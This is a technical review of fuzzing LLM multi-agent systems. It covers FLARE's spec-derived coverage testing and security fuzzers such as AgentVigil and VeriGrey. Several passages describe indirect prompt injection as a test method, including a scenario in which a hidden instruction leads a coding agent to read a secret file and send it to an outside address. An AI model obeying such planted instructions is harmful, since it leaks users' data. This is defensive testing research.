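# Fuzzing LLM-based multi-agent systems: white-box reliability testing and black-box security testing

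## Background: fuzzing, multi-agent systems and two separate distinctions

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many automatically generated or altered inputs and watching for failures. The term dates to 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs, according to the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018). Fuzzing has since become standard in security work. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and more than 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

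Since 2025, researchers have adapted fuzzing to LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions, including calls to external tools such as a web search or a file reader. A multi-agent system consists of several LLM agents with separate roles that exchange messages and work toward one goal. These systems can fail in unfamiliar ways, such as when agents get stuck in a loop, skip a required tool call, or follow an instruction that an attacker planted in an email.

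*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that reads the source code of a multi-agent system and looks for functional failures, meaning runs in which the system does not do its job. AgentVigil, a tool from 2025, needs no access to the code and looks for inputs that an attacker could exploit. Both tools are built around the same loop, which is much older than either.

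### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts from a pool of stored test cases, or seeds. Manès and colleagues reduce the many fuzzers in the literature to one general algorithm. In a coverage-guided fuzzer, which favours test cases that reach something not reached before, the algorithm comes to this:

1. Choose a seed from the pool. Many fuzzers have a rule for how much effort each seed gets, which The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls a power schedule.
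2. Mutate the seed, that is, alter it to produce a new test case. The popular fuzzer AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) makes small changes to one seed or joins the first half of one to the second half of another.
3. Run the system under test, the program that the tester wants to examine, on the new test case.
4. Record coverage, a measure of how much of the program's code or behaviour the tests have exercised.
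5. Keep the test case as a new seed if it added coverage, and otherwise discard it.
6. Judge the run. Whatever decides if a run passed or failed is the oracle. Then return to step 1, until time runs out.

The classical coverage measure is branch coverage, the share of all branches in a program that at least one test has taken. A branch is one of the two possible outcomes, true or false, of a condition in the program. Under the classical oracle, a run fails if the program crashes.

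The toy program in *Greybox Fuzzing* shows why the combination works. In plain words its five lines are:

```
if the 1st character is "b":
    if the 2nd character is "a":
        if the 3rd character is "d":
            if the 4th character is "!":
                crash
```

The four conditions create eight branches. The only seed, "good", fails the first condition, so it covers one branch. Eventually a mutation produces "bood", which passes the first condition and fails the second. This brings the total to three branches, so the fuzzer keeps "bood" as a seed. Further mutations produce "baod", which brings the total to five, then "badd", which brings it to seven, and finally "bad!", which covers the last branch and crashes the program.

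A fuzzer that sends random four-byte strings and learns nothing from the runs will hit "bad!" about once in 4.3 billion tries (256⁴). A fuzzer that always works on its newest seed needs far fewer. If each mutation replaces one randomly chosen character with one of 256 values, the one useful change has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The fuzzer needs four such changes, so it should take roughly 4,100 mutations on average. *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of course notes for SWEN90006, gives a figure of the same order of magnitude, some thousands of mutations even for a naive fuzzer.

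The course notes also describe a case where coverage guidance fails. If the program compares all four characters with "bad!" in a single step, there is only one condition. A partly correct guess such as "badd" then covers nothing that "good" did not, and the fuzzer has to search blindly again. Coverage guidance therefore depends on coverage increasing in small steps as inputs get closer to the fault, and the crash oracle depends on the fault causing a crash. In a system of LLM agents, coverage does not necessarily increase this way, and faults do not necessarily cause crashes.

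### The parts of a multi-agent system

Each agent in a typical system has a name, a role, a plain-language prompt describing what it should do, and often tools it can call. The developer must also decide how the agents take turns. Hui and colleagues distinguish workflow-based interaction, in which explicit rules constrain the speaking order (most simply a fixed sequence), from free-form interaction, in which the order emerges during the run. In free-form systems, a selector, often a language model, reads the conversation so far and picks the next speaker. A fixed order is easier to control but adapts less well when the task develops unexpectedly.

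AutoGen, the open-source framework for which Hui and colleagues built FLARE, offers both. According to *autogen_agentchat.teams*, Microsoft's reference documentation for AutoGen's ready-made teams, agents in a round-robin team speak in rotation. In a selector team, a model chooses the next speaker after every message, and by default the candidates exclude the agent that has just spoken. If the model picks that agent anyway, AutoGen logs a warning. Other team types let the current speaker hand over to a named agent, or follow a graph the developer defined in advance.

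The developer must also specify when the run should stop. Commonly, it ends when an agent writes a keyword such as "TERMINATE" or when the number of messages reaches a cap. A round-robin team without any such rule runs indefinitely. The keyword check is ordinary code, but it fires only if a language model writes that word during its turn.

ShortsMaker, an open-source application that makes short videos, shows how this can go wrong. It has four agents. A script writer works from the user's description, a voice actor and a graphic designer work from the script, and a director needs the output of all three. The director must call an external service to generate the video and then end the run. Hui and colleagues report that the application's communication setting does not allow an agent to speak twice in a row, so the director cannot end the run after generating the video, and the run continues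 in a loop.

Hui and colleagues treat ShortsMaker as a fixed-order system but do not say which setting causes the restriction. In AutoGen, a round-robin team would produce it because the turn always passes to the next agent. A selector team with its default candidate list would also produce it for the most part. They also do not explain why the director does not end the run on its next turn. The other agents may have started a second video by then, but this is a guess.

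They offer the bug as an example of what conventional testing misses, for several reasons: the input space is huge, conventional tools cannot judge whether the application did its job, and developers tend to write only one or two test cases for the main function. The size of the input space looks like the weakest reason for this bug. The fault is in a configuration setting, so almost any request that produces a finished video should trigger it, and a fuzzer would hardly have to search. Recognising the bug is harder because the run produces a video without raising an exception, and stops normally if the developer has capped the number of turns.

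### Where the classical loop breaks down

A classical fuzzer does not need a description of what a program is for, because a crash is a failure in almost any program. The loop in ShortsMaker is a failure only because the director should stop after making the video. To detect it, a tester needs a specification, a structured statement of what the system should do. Multi-agent applications rarely come with one. According to Hui and colleagues, the intended behaviour is scattered across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files, much of it in vague free text.

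Even with a specification, someone or something must decide whether a given run satisfies it. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that it is especially acute for agents. A conventional test compares the output with one expected value, but an agent may answer the same request in several acceptable ways, and what is acceptable can depend on whether a product manager or a technical lead asked. A check has to allow this variation while still catching real faults.

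Huo and colleagues point to metamorphic testing as a useful foundation. It replaces the expected value with a relation between runs. For example, if a user asks for the cheapest flight and then asks again in other words, the two answers should agree. This test needs a much less detailed specification, but it only catches inconsistency, so a system that is wrong in the same way every time will pass. The ShortsMaker loop would probably pass, since it should occur however the user phrases the request.

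Agent failures are also hard to notice. A conventional program often throws an exception where it goes wrong, but an agent can misread an instruction in its first step and show no sign of trouble until much later. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing reported issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps. They conclude that testers should examine the trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations, because many failures appear nowhere else. The oracle then has to interpret a long and mostly irrelevant text instead of performing a yes-or-no check on a process.

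The coverage signal is also less informative, because the model determines most of the behaviour and the surrounding code determines little. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, executes the same code whether it calls its tool for reading a file or its tool for modifying one, although the consequences are very different. Branch coverage would therefore not increase when the agent went from reading files to modifying them. As in the toy program with the single comparison, the fuzzer would make progress without any change in the signal. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for measuring how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised an agent, and report that practitioners rely on project-specific judgements instead.

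Mutation also needs rethinking. Changing random bytes works well enough on an input like "good", but an agent's input is usually a request in natural language, and random changes turn it into gibberish that the model rejects or ignores. Zhang and colleagues therefore want mutations that keep the prompt meaningful.

Finally, a language model samples its output, so the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next even though the system has not changed. Huo and colleagues observe that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, random sampling or a temporary condition in the environment.

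Random sampling in the model affects which seeds a fuzzer keeps, as well as its verdicts. In the toy program, "bood" reaches the second condition every time. When a mutated test case leads an agent to new behaviour, the mutation may have caused it, or the model may have sampled differently. In the second case, the fuzzer stores a seed with no particular value and spends effort testing mutations of it. Repeating every run would help to distinguish the two cases, but would require many more model calls.

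### What the tester can see and what the tester seeks

Testers classify fuzzers as black-box, grey-box or white-box by how much information the fuzzer has about the program. Manès and colleagues classify them by what the fuzzer observes in each run. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A grey-box fuzzer also observes some internal information, such as code coverage, so the search that led from "good" to "bad!" was grey-box fuzzing. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals and uses the result to construct test cases.

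In classical usage, white-box fuzzing means dynamic symbolic execution, for which Patrice Godefroid introduced the term in 2007. The fuzzer runs the program on some input and collects the conditions along the path as constraints on that input. It then reverses one of them and passes the new set to a constraint solver, which finds an input that satisfies it. In the toy program, "good" yields the constraint that the first character is not "b". Reversing it gives an input that starts with "b", and three more rounds give "bad!" without guessing. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) reports that tools of this kind perform worse as programs grow large. The narrow meaning is still in use, and *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) describes white-box fuzzers as implementations of symbolic execution.

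FLARE reads the source code before testing starts to establish what the agents should do and which behaviours are possible, then uses the logs of the runs to guide testing. It does not solve path constraints. By the criterion of Manès and colleagues, it would be closer to grey-box, though they concede that the boundaries are not always clear even for ordinary fuzzers.

For tools that test agents, a looser set of definitions is more useful:

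- White-box testing reads the application's source code to derive tests, specifications or targets.
- Grey-box testing records some internal events of a run, such as tool calls, and uses them as feedback.
- Black-box testing uses only inputs and externally visible outcomes.

The tester's goal is a separate distinction. FLARE looks for functional failures, while AgentVigil looks for flaws that an attacker can exploit. Manès and colleagues define fuzz testing as a search for violations of a security policy, which taken strictly would exclude most of what FLARE does. But they add that, in theory, a focus on security need only change the oracle in the testing process. Other differences arise in practice because developers test their own software and can usually read the code, while the people who run fuzzers are more often outsiders.

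This probably explains why the two distinctions tend to merge, with white-box reliability testing on one side and black-box attacks on the other. Nothing in the method ties them together. A company can attack its own agent with the code open on the desk, and a customer who has never seen the code can check whether a purchased agent does what the vendor promised. Tools exist for all four combinations:

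| | Looks for functional failures | Looks for exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| White-box: reads the source code | FLARE | AgentFuzz |
| Black-box: uses inputs and visible outcomes | ToolFuzz | AgentVigil |

AgentFuzz uses an agent's code to look for taint-style vulnerabilities, flaws that let attacker-controlled text reach a dangerous operation such as command execution. AgentVigil uses indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, and its only feedback is whether the attack succeeded. ToolFuzz tests the tools that agents call. It fits its cell loosely because Huo and colleagues describe it as fuzzing tool runtimes, and an error inside a tool is not always visible from outside the agent. VeriGrey, the security fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, records the sequence of tool calls in each run, so it is grey-box and belongs between the two rows on the right.

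The oracle problem is easier in security testing than in reliability testing, because an attacker's goal defines what counts as success. In one scenario from Zhang and colleagues, Gemini CLI receives a hidden instruction to read a secret file and send its contents to an outside address. The tester only has to check whether the contents were sent, and doesn't need to know what the agent was supposed to be doing. Someone looking for functional failures does need to know that, so they must obtain a specification before judging any run.

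FLARE and AgentVigil, the two tools that best represent their lines of work, therefore differ both in their access to the code and in the kind of failure they look for. Either difference could explain a gap between their results, and we can't tell which from a direct comparison.

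## Deriving a specification from the agents' source code

Before FLARE runs any tests, a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the application and writes the missing specification. In another call, the model lists the behaviours and speaking orders that the system allows, which together form the behaviour space. FLARE then judges runs against the specification and measures coverage against the behaviour space, so a mistake at this stage affects every later result.

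### From code to a four-part specification

The model receives the application's source code, the framework's rules and a description of the expected input. It needs the framework's rules because much of a system's behavior isn't specified in its own code. For example, AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, limits a group chat to 10 rounds by default. Microsoft's AutoGen has no default limit for round-robin and selector teams, but has a default limit of 20 turns for Magentic-One teams, in which an orchestrator manages the other agents. If a developer doesn't set a limit, the choice of framework and team type therefore determines whether the system is guaranteed to stop.

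Framework defaults that don't appear in the application's code also affect which agent may speak. An AutoGen selector team normally skips the last speaker, but that agent gets another turn if the model fails three times to name a valid speaker.

The prompt has the model reason in three steps before producing any output. The reasoning covers the communication pattern (which agent sends what kind of message to which other agent, and what triggers it) and the definitions of the agents. The model then writes the specification in JSON, in four parts. The right-hand column below illustrates what each part could contain for ShortsMaker, the video application whose director cannot end the run. The example is based on Hui and colleagues' description of the application and is not FLARE's output.

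| Part | What it holds | Illustration for ShortsMaker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent relationships | The fixed speaking order or, in a free-form system, the dependencies between agents | The voice actor and the graphic designer need the script; the director needs the output of all three |
| Termination | The condition under which the run should end | The run ends once the director has generated the video |
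| Task execution | Each agent's responsibilities and expected output | The script writer turns the user's description into a script |
| Tool calls | Which agent uses which tool, and with what parameters | The director calls the external video service |

The four parts correspond to the four kinds of functional failure that FLARE can report. If the model leaves out a requirement at this stage, FLARE has no stated basis for enforcing it later.

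### Listing behaviours and legal orders

The call that builds the behaviour space uses the same inputs and reasoning chain and differs only in its instructions, including the worked examples and output format.

The model first identifies the agents from signs in the code, such as a call that starts a chat or a setting for human input, and uses each agent's name as its identifier. It then divides each agent's work into numbered atomic tasks and attaches the matching tool call to each task. ShortsMaker's director, for example, could have one task for generating the video through the external service and another for ending the run. Every entry in the list has the agent's name, its class in the framework and a short description of the behaviour.

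FLARE adds three anomalies that don't come from the developer's description of the tasks:

- an agent produces empty utterances for three turns
- agents continue in an unproductive loop after the run should have ended
- an agent's output drifts away from its objective

The other half of the behaviour space is a list of legal speaking orders, each a complete sequence of agent names. For a workflow-based system, the model extracts the order from the rules. With a fixed order, ShortsMaker has one legal path: script writer, voice actor, graphic designer, director, and then the end of the run.

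Free-form systems need more interpretation. If the code shows directly which agent invokes which, the model uses those relationships. Otherwise, it infers from the task which agents depend on each other and lists every order that respects those dependencies. In a free-form ShortsMaker, the voice actor and the graphic designer both need the script but not each other's work, so either can go first and there are two legal paths.

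The ShortsMaker example illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works. Hui and colleagues include ShortsMaker in the prompt as a worked example, and use Italian Estate Analyst, a property-investment application, as the example for free-form systems. Both are also among the applications on which they evaluate FLARE, so for these two the prompt already contained an answer when the model listed the legal orders.

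A mistake about dependencies can also make a failure look legal. Suppose the model overlooks that the director needs the voice recording. The script writer still has to go first and the graphic designer has to go before the director, but the voice actor can now go at any point after the script writer. That allows three orders instead of two. In the extra order, the director makes the video before the voice actor has recorded anything, so FLARE would count a run with a silent video as having followed a legal path.

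### How the number of orders grows

If *k* agents each speak once and none depends on another, they can speak in *k*! orders. Five agents allow 120 orders and eight allow 40,320. Dependencies greatly reduce this number. ShortsMaker's four agents would have 24 orders without dependencies, but only the middle two can swap, which leaves two. The number of legal paths therefore depends more on how many agents can work side by side than on how many there are in total. If ShortsMaker's developer added a composer and a subtitle writer that also worked only from the script, the middle would have four agents and there would be 24 legal paths.

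FLARE states only one limit on paths, an instruction in the prompt to truncate any that exceed the system's maximum number of turns. This limit is important for systems that contain loops. In one example from Microsoft's documentation, agent A passes its work to agent B, which either approves it and passes it to agent C or rejects it and returns it to A. B can reject the work any number of times, so the system has infinitely many legal paths. With a cap of seven turns, only three complete paths remain, in which B rejects the work zero, one or two times.

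Truncation does little to reduce the number of paths, though, because that number depends mainly on the freedom to reorder agents. Five independent agents that each speak once produce paths of length five, so a cap of 10 turns leaves all 120 possible paths. Even a cap of three turns, which would stop the system before two of the agents had spoken, leaves 5 × 4 × 3 = 60.

A language model also has to write out the whole list. It could manage 120 sequences, but 40,320 seems far too many for a single response, and a partial list would make coverage look better than it is. Hui and colleagues ask the model for complete paths, which may have caused few problems in their evaluation, where the applications have 80 to 550 lines of code. A large free-form system would probably need a different approach, such as asking the model only for the dependencies and letting an ordinary program count or sample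 the orders.

Another drawback of truncation is that it assumes the developer's turn limit is correct. If a developer set ShortsMaker's limit to three turns by mistake, the only legal path in the fixed order would stop before the director, and a run that never produced a video would match that path completely. The specification can still expose the mistake, because its termination part requires a finished video and FLARE counts stopping too early as a failure. But FLARE then treats the same limit as a rule in the behaviour space and as a suspected fault in the specification.

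### How accurate are the specifications?

Hui and colleagues checked the specifications for 16 AutoGen applications: the 15 projects with the most stars in a GitHub search and one official example. Each application's specification has four parts, and the raters judged 61 of the 64 parts (95%) correct. The three errors concerned settings whose meaning is ambiguous in AutoGen's free-discussion mode. With Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1, 63 parts were correct. That difference is too small to show that one model is better at the task.

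The raters were three of the paper's authors. Two reviewed each part independently, and the third settled disagreements. Hui and colleagues call the procedure double-blind because the two reviewers did not know the source of the specifications or how FLARE had generated them. This blinding may have achieved little, since the reviewers were co-authors and every specification in the check came from FLARE.

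The two reviewers' ratings had a linear weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.85. This statistic compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The weighting counts each disagreement in proportion to its size. A value of 0.85 means the raters disagreed about 15% as much as chance would predict. That is strong agreement, but it only shows that they applied the same standard. Two raters would also agree perfectly if they misunderstood an application in the same way.

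The reviewers assessed whether each part followed the functional logic and the compliance rules in FLARE's own prompt. Hui and colleagues describe the result as alignment with the ground truth, but mention no reference specification by the applications' developers. The figure of 61 out of 64 is therefore best read as a measure of fidelity to the source material. It shows that the model mostly extracted what it was supposed to from the material it had. If a developer had made a mistake in that material and the model copied it accurately, a reviewer could still be right to mark the part as correct under these criteria.

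The count may also understate the error rate for a user, because FLARE judges every run of an application against the same specification. If the three errors were in three different applications, 3 of the 16 applications (19%) had a faulty specification. The 64 parts do not include the behaviour space, so the result doesn't measure the accuracy of the lists of behaviours and legal orders.

### Can a specification inherit the developer's mistakes?

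The main objection to FLARE's first phase is that it derives what a system should do from that system's own source code. If the source is wrong, the specification may be wrong in the same way, and the test will then pass despite the error.

Reading the code to decide what is correct is common. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, examines 20 methods that use language models to generate oracles. Of these, 60% give the model the code of the function under test, 30% a specification, and 20% documentation, and these groups can overlap.

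In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a systematic review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) distinguish oracles by what could be cited to defend their verdicts. An oracle derived from the implementation accepts whatever the code does now, so it can catch a later change but not an existing bug. An oracle derived from a specification relies on an external description of the intended behaviour, which may be as informal as a comment documenting a function. Just over half of the reviewed studies reach their verdicts without any specification.

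*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives evidence of this danger. The study injected faults into 145 past code changes from three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code, with access to the faulty version but not the correct one. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others either passed on both versions or failed on both.

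In one case from SciPy, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, which made an ordinary default call raise an error. The model wrote a test that required the error, so fixing the fault would make the test fail.

These percentages don't transfer directly to FLARE. Charoosaei and colleagues followed standard practice in test generation and let the model revise each test for up to six turns until the test passed on the given code. This strongly favours tests that agree with the fault, whereas FLARE does not revise its specification to fit the runs it observes. However, Charoosaei and colleagues also cite earlier work in which tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults instead of 25%. A model given faulty code seems to treat at least some of the faults as intended.

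A multi-agent application contains more than one account of what it should do. The prompts describe in plain language what each agent is for and when it should finish, while the configuration determines who can speak and how long the run can last. For ShortsMaker, a specification based on the configuration alone would probably treat the endless rotation of speakers as correct. FLARE finds the bug because its specification also includes the director's duty to end the run, which conflicts with the communication setting.

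A small experiment gives this reply some support. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) took 10 real bugs from a Java library and wrote a plain-language requirement for each from the developers' fix. They then asked five language models to write oracles from the requirement without seeing the code. For four of the five models, the oracles agreed more with a reference based on the requirement than with the program's behaviour. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 89% against the reference and 86% against the program.

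The margin is narrow partly because the reference and the program agreed in 96% of cases, which left little room for a wider one. The researchers also wrote the requirements after studying the fixes, so the requirements already reflected the right behaviour. Ma and Eistv present the work as a pilot. It suggests that a model can follow a written statement of intent when it has nothing else to go on. FLARE's model sees the prompts and the configuration together, and when they conflict it could follow either one. It would have to follow the prompt to expose the bug in ShortsMaker, but how often it does so in general is unknown.

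The reply also has a limit, because an agent's prompt both describes the intended behaviour and produces it, whereas a comment in ordinary software has no effect when the program runs. Suppose ShortsMaker's developer forgot to mention the voice recording in the director's prompt. The director might then make silent videos, and a specification based on the same prompt would not require sound. Nothing in the source code would contradict the mistake unless another prompt or a comment mentioned that the video needs a voice.

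The three added anomalies help a little, since they do not depend on the developer having thought of them. But only the empty utterances are fully independent of the source. To detect a loop that continues after the run should have ended, FLARE uses a termination condition taken from the application, and to detect drift it uses an objective taken from the same place.

We should therefore expect FLARE to be good at finding places where an application contradicts itself or an agent deviates from its prompt, but poor at finding prompts that specify the wrong behavior. Researchers could test this by planting known errors separately in prompts and in configuration settings, then counting how many of each reappear as requirements in the extracted specification. In the meantime, developers can guard against such errors by reading and correcting the specification before testing starts. Mughal and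 Bilal stress that people can inspect a specification, and FLARE's is short enough to read through.

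## Measuring coverage when a model decides the behaviour

Branch coverage is a weak signal for an LLM agent, because a few lines of code can carry out almost any action in the model's output. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that count the agents' actions, speaking orders, tool calls and transfers of control.

### What branch coverage misses and what it still catches

The core of many agents is a short loop:

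```
repeat:
    reply = ask the model
    if the reply names a tool:
        run that tool
    else:
        return the reply to the user
```

The loop has one condition, so it has two branches. A run that calls one tool and then answers takes both, which brings branch coverage of the loop to 100%. Coverage stays the same if a later run deletes a file, calls the same tool forty times or gives the user an invented answer.

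In practice, too, an application can have complete code coverage and still contain faults. When Hui and colleagues compared FLARE with three other fuzzers, all four tools executed every statement and took every branch in one application, Workflow Designer. FLARE still reported five functional failures in it.

The case against branch coverage is weaker for large agents, which contain a lot of code that checks, parses and routes the model's output. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined this code in ten popular open-source agents, including the personal assistant OpenClaw and the coding agent OpenHands. They call the software around the model the harness, and built a tool to find the part of it whose data or control flow depends on what the model returned. The tool starts from every call to a model and follows the returned values through the program until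 no further code depends on them.

They then ran the developers' own tests and recorded what those tests executed. They also injected small artificial faults into the model-dependent code and counted how many made a test fail. The averages over the ten agents were:

| | Whole project | Model-dependent code |
|---|---|---|
| Lines executed | 49.5% | 44.3% |
| Branches taken | 36.8% | 41.2% |
| Injected faults detected | not measured | 33.6% |

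Xiong and colleagues conclude that model-dependent code gets too little testing for its importance. The figures support this, but they don't show that developers neglect this code more than the rest of the project. Line coverage was lower for model-dependent code than for the whole project in eight of the ten agents, but average branch coverage was higher. Coverage also varied widely between agents. Tests executed 5% of the model-dependent lines in RD-Agent, a research tool, and 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable helpers that produce realistic fake model replies, which make it easy to test how the agent handles unusual replies.

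Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 conditions from the model-dependent code. Existing tests exercised every outcome of 26% of them, some outcomes of another 25%, and no outcome of the remaining half. Conditions that control agent orchestration had the lowest coverage of any group, with 14% fully exercised and 63% never reached. Tests fully exercised 38% of the conditions on tool actions. They suggest this difference arises because tool calls follow an explicit format, so a developer can easily write varied and valid ones, whereas orchestration depends on a state that builds up over a long run.

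Many of these branches matter because a well-behaved model rarely triggers them. In the study's sample program, the harness takes the tool name from the model's reply, looks it up in a table, and parses the arguments as JSON. A misspelled name or malformed arguments would raise an exception, but a fuzzer that runs the real model might wait a long time for such a reply. Hui and colleagues attribute most of the branches that FLARE missed to error handling that is either unreachable or reserved for rare anomalies. The handling of rare anomalies is worth testing, probably with a fake model rather than more fuzzing. Low branch coverage is therefore a useful warning about the harness, but raising it reveals little about how the agents behave.

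An older approach measures coverage inside the model. In 2017, the testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Researchers later disputed whether raising it helped to find faults. It is also impractical for most agents, because companies that sell access to a model through an interface generally don't reveal its neuron activity. Newer measures are based on the agents' behaviour.

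### Coverage against a list of behaviours

FLARE has two measures. Both divide by a list that a language model wrote from the source code before testing began:

intra-agent coverage = listed behaviours seen in at least one test ÷ all listed behaviours

inter-agent coverage = legal speaking orders seen in at least one test ÷ all legal speaking orders

FLARE keeps a table with a row for each agent and a column for each behaviour. After a run, a language model reads the full log and decides which of the listed behaviours occurred, and FLARE marks the corresponding cells. This step needs a model because the log is mostly free text, so an exact comparison would rarely find a match.

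The accuracy check on FLARE's specifications did not include this matching step. Errors in it accumulate because one wrong match counts a behaviour as seen for the rest of the campaign. If the model wrongly reported a certain behaviour in 2% of runs, the chance of at least one false match in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

For the second measure, FLARE uses a language model to match the sequence of speakers against the legal orders. It first compares them directly. For more complicated runs, it then relaxes the comparison by merging consecutive messages from the same agent, treating nested tool calls as part of the surrounding turn, and reordering steps that don't depend on each other.

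Some relaxation is necessary because a run is still legal if, for example, ShortsMaker's voice actor sends its work in two messages. But the reordering rule conflicts with the way FLARE counts orders. In a free-form version of ShortsMaker, the two legal orders differ only in whether the voice actor or the graphic designer goes first, so once FLARE reorders independent steps, a run that followed one order also matches the other. Direct comparison probably identifies the right order when a run matches one exactly. A run that needs relaxing for some other reason could match either order, and a lenient model might count both as covered.

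Hui and colleagues report that FLARE reached 100% inter-agent coverage on the real ShortsMaker, whose fixed order gives it only one path. Intra-agent coverage was 85.7%, or 100% without the three anomalies they call boundary behaviours (empty utterances, unproductive loops and drift from the objective). The 85.7% would fit 12 of 14 behaviours, but this fraction is inferred by combining the overall percentage with an example of a single test in which two boundary behaviours were missing. If the list of behaviours contains each anomaly once, the other 11 entries are ordinary tasks and FLARE covered one anomaly, most likely the loop.

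The full percentage is hard to interpret because it includes anomalies, which are failures. A system that never fails can't reach 100%, so a low score could mean either poor tests or a good system. The version without anomalies avoids this problem.

The 14 entries also don't fit the other fuzzers' scores. Two of them scored 66.7% on ShortsMaker, but no whole number of entries out of 14 gives that percentage. The mismatch is clearer for Joke Maker, where the four tools scored 77.8%, 75%, 66.7% and 90%. The shortest list that could give all four percentages has 180 entries, which is implausible for a program of at most 550 lines. Unless the percentages are averages over several runs, the tools were probably scored against different lists, so their intra-agent coverage isn't strictly comparable.

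Another oddity is that ShortsMaker scores 100% on ordinary tasks and on its legal order, even though FLARE reports that its director can't end the run after making the video. The specification lists ending the run among the director's tasks, and the legal path includes it. Either the run ended in some other way, perhaps on a later turn, or the model wrongly accepted a match.

### Novelty in the tool calls

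VeriGrey, the grey-box security fuzzer, works without a list. It compares the tool calls in each run with those in all earlier runs. Zhang and colleagues use three tests:

- **New tool:** the run calls a tool that no earlier run called.
- **New transition:** one call directly follows another in a combination that no earlier run contained.
- **New sequence:** no earlier run made exactly this series of calls.

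VeriGrey keeps a test case as a seed if it produces a new sequence. It then makes one mutation from the seed for each of three criteria the test case meets: a new sequence, a new transition and a new tool. The criteria overlap, because a new transition always makes the whole sequence new, and a new tool normally brings a new transition.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose ShortsMaker's voice actor has a tool called *voice*, its graphic designer has *image*, and its director has *video*. Five runs might go as follows:

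| Run | Tool calls | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | voice, image, video | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 2 | voice, image, video | no | no | no | none, discarded |
| 3 | voice, image, image, video | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 4 | voice, image, video, voice, image, video | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 5 | the same three calls, three times over | no | no | yes | 1 |

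In run 4, the agents start again after finishing the video. The transition from *video* to *voice* is new, so the fuzzer detects the loop without any description of what ShortsMaker should do. But it doesn't identify the loop as a fault. Each additional lap produces another new sequence, so the fuzzer could keep storing seeds that differ only in the length of the loop.

The example compares only tool names, but VeriGrey's label for each call also includes the arguments, such as a file path. If the comparison used the whole label, almost every run of ShortsMaker would look new, because each script sends different text to *voice*. Run 2 could then pass all three tests. With names alone, reading a public file looks the same as reading a secret one. A tester has to decide which differences in the arguments matter for the application.

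### Coverage of the declared structure

A list of things to cover can also come from the program's declarations, without a language model's interpretation. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) imports an application and builds a graph from its declared agents, tools and handovers. Each agent and tool is a node. An edge can mean that an agent may use a tool, must not use a tool, or can delegate (pass control) to another agent.

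Every item that a test should exercise is an obligation. For each kind of obligation, the formula is the same:

coverage = obligations that at least one test exercised ÷ all obligations of that kind

If there are no obligations of a kind, its coverage is 1. The four criteria differ in what counts as an obligation:

- **Agent coverage:** every agent that control can reach from the starting agent takes part in a test.
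- **Allowed-tool coverage:** every agent calls every tool that it may use.
- **Restricted-tool coverage:** for every forbidden pair of agent and tool, a test produces explicit evidence, such as a blocked call or a recorded attempt. The absence of a call is not enough.
- **Delegation coverage:** control passes along every delegation edge.

If only one agent may use each of the invented tools for ShortsMaker, there are 12 pairs of agent and tool, three allowed and nine restricted. If the agents speak in rotation, there are four transfers, including one from the director back to the script writer. Together with the four agents, these pairs and transfers make 20 obligations. After the five runs in the table, agent coverage is 4/4, allowed-tool coverage 3/3, restricted-tool coverage 0/9 and delegation coverage 4/4.

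If the first three runs had stopped after the video, they alone would have given 3/4 coverage for delegation. The missing transfer starts the loop, so a tester following the criterion would treat the first step of the bug as a gap in the tests. The graph shows what the configuration permits, but not that the run should have stopped.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried the criteria on ten applications built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, which together had 403 obligations. A language model had up to five attempts to write a user request that met each tool or delegation obligation, and it received the record of each failed attempt as feedback. One obligation was a handover from a general assistant to a Spanish-speaking one. Requests for help in Spanish failed because the general assistant answered them itself, once in English. The first answer may have satisfied a user, but it did not test the handover.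 The fourth request suggested connecting the user with someone who could assist in Spanish, and the handover took place.

| Kind of obligation | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool | 65 | tests exercised 45 (69%) |
| Delegation | 41 | tests exercised 31 (76%) |
| Restricted tool | 248 | tests provoked 23 forbidden attempts (9%) |

The remaining 49 obligations concern reachable agents. The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 for allowed tools and 36 of 48 for delegation, but only the totals in the table add up to 403. All results come from single runs with fake tools, so repeating the experiment could change them.

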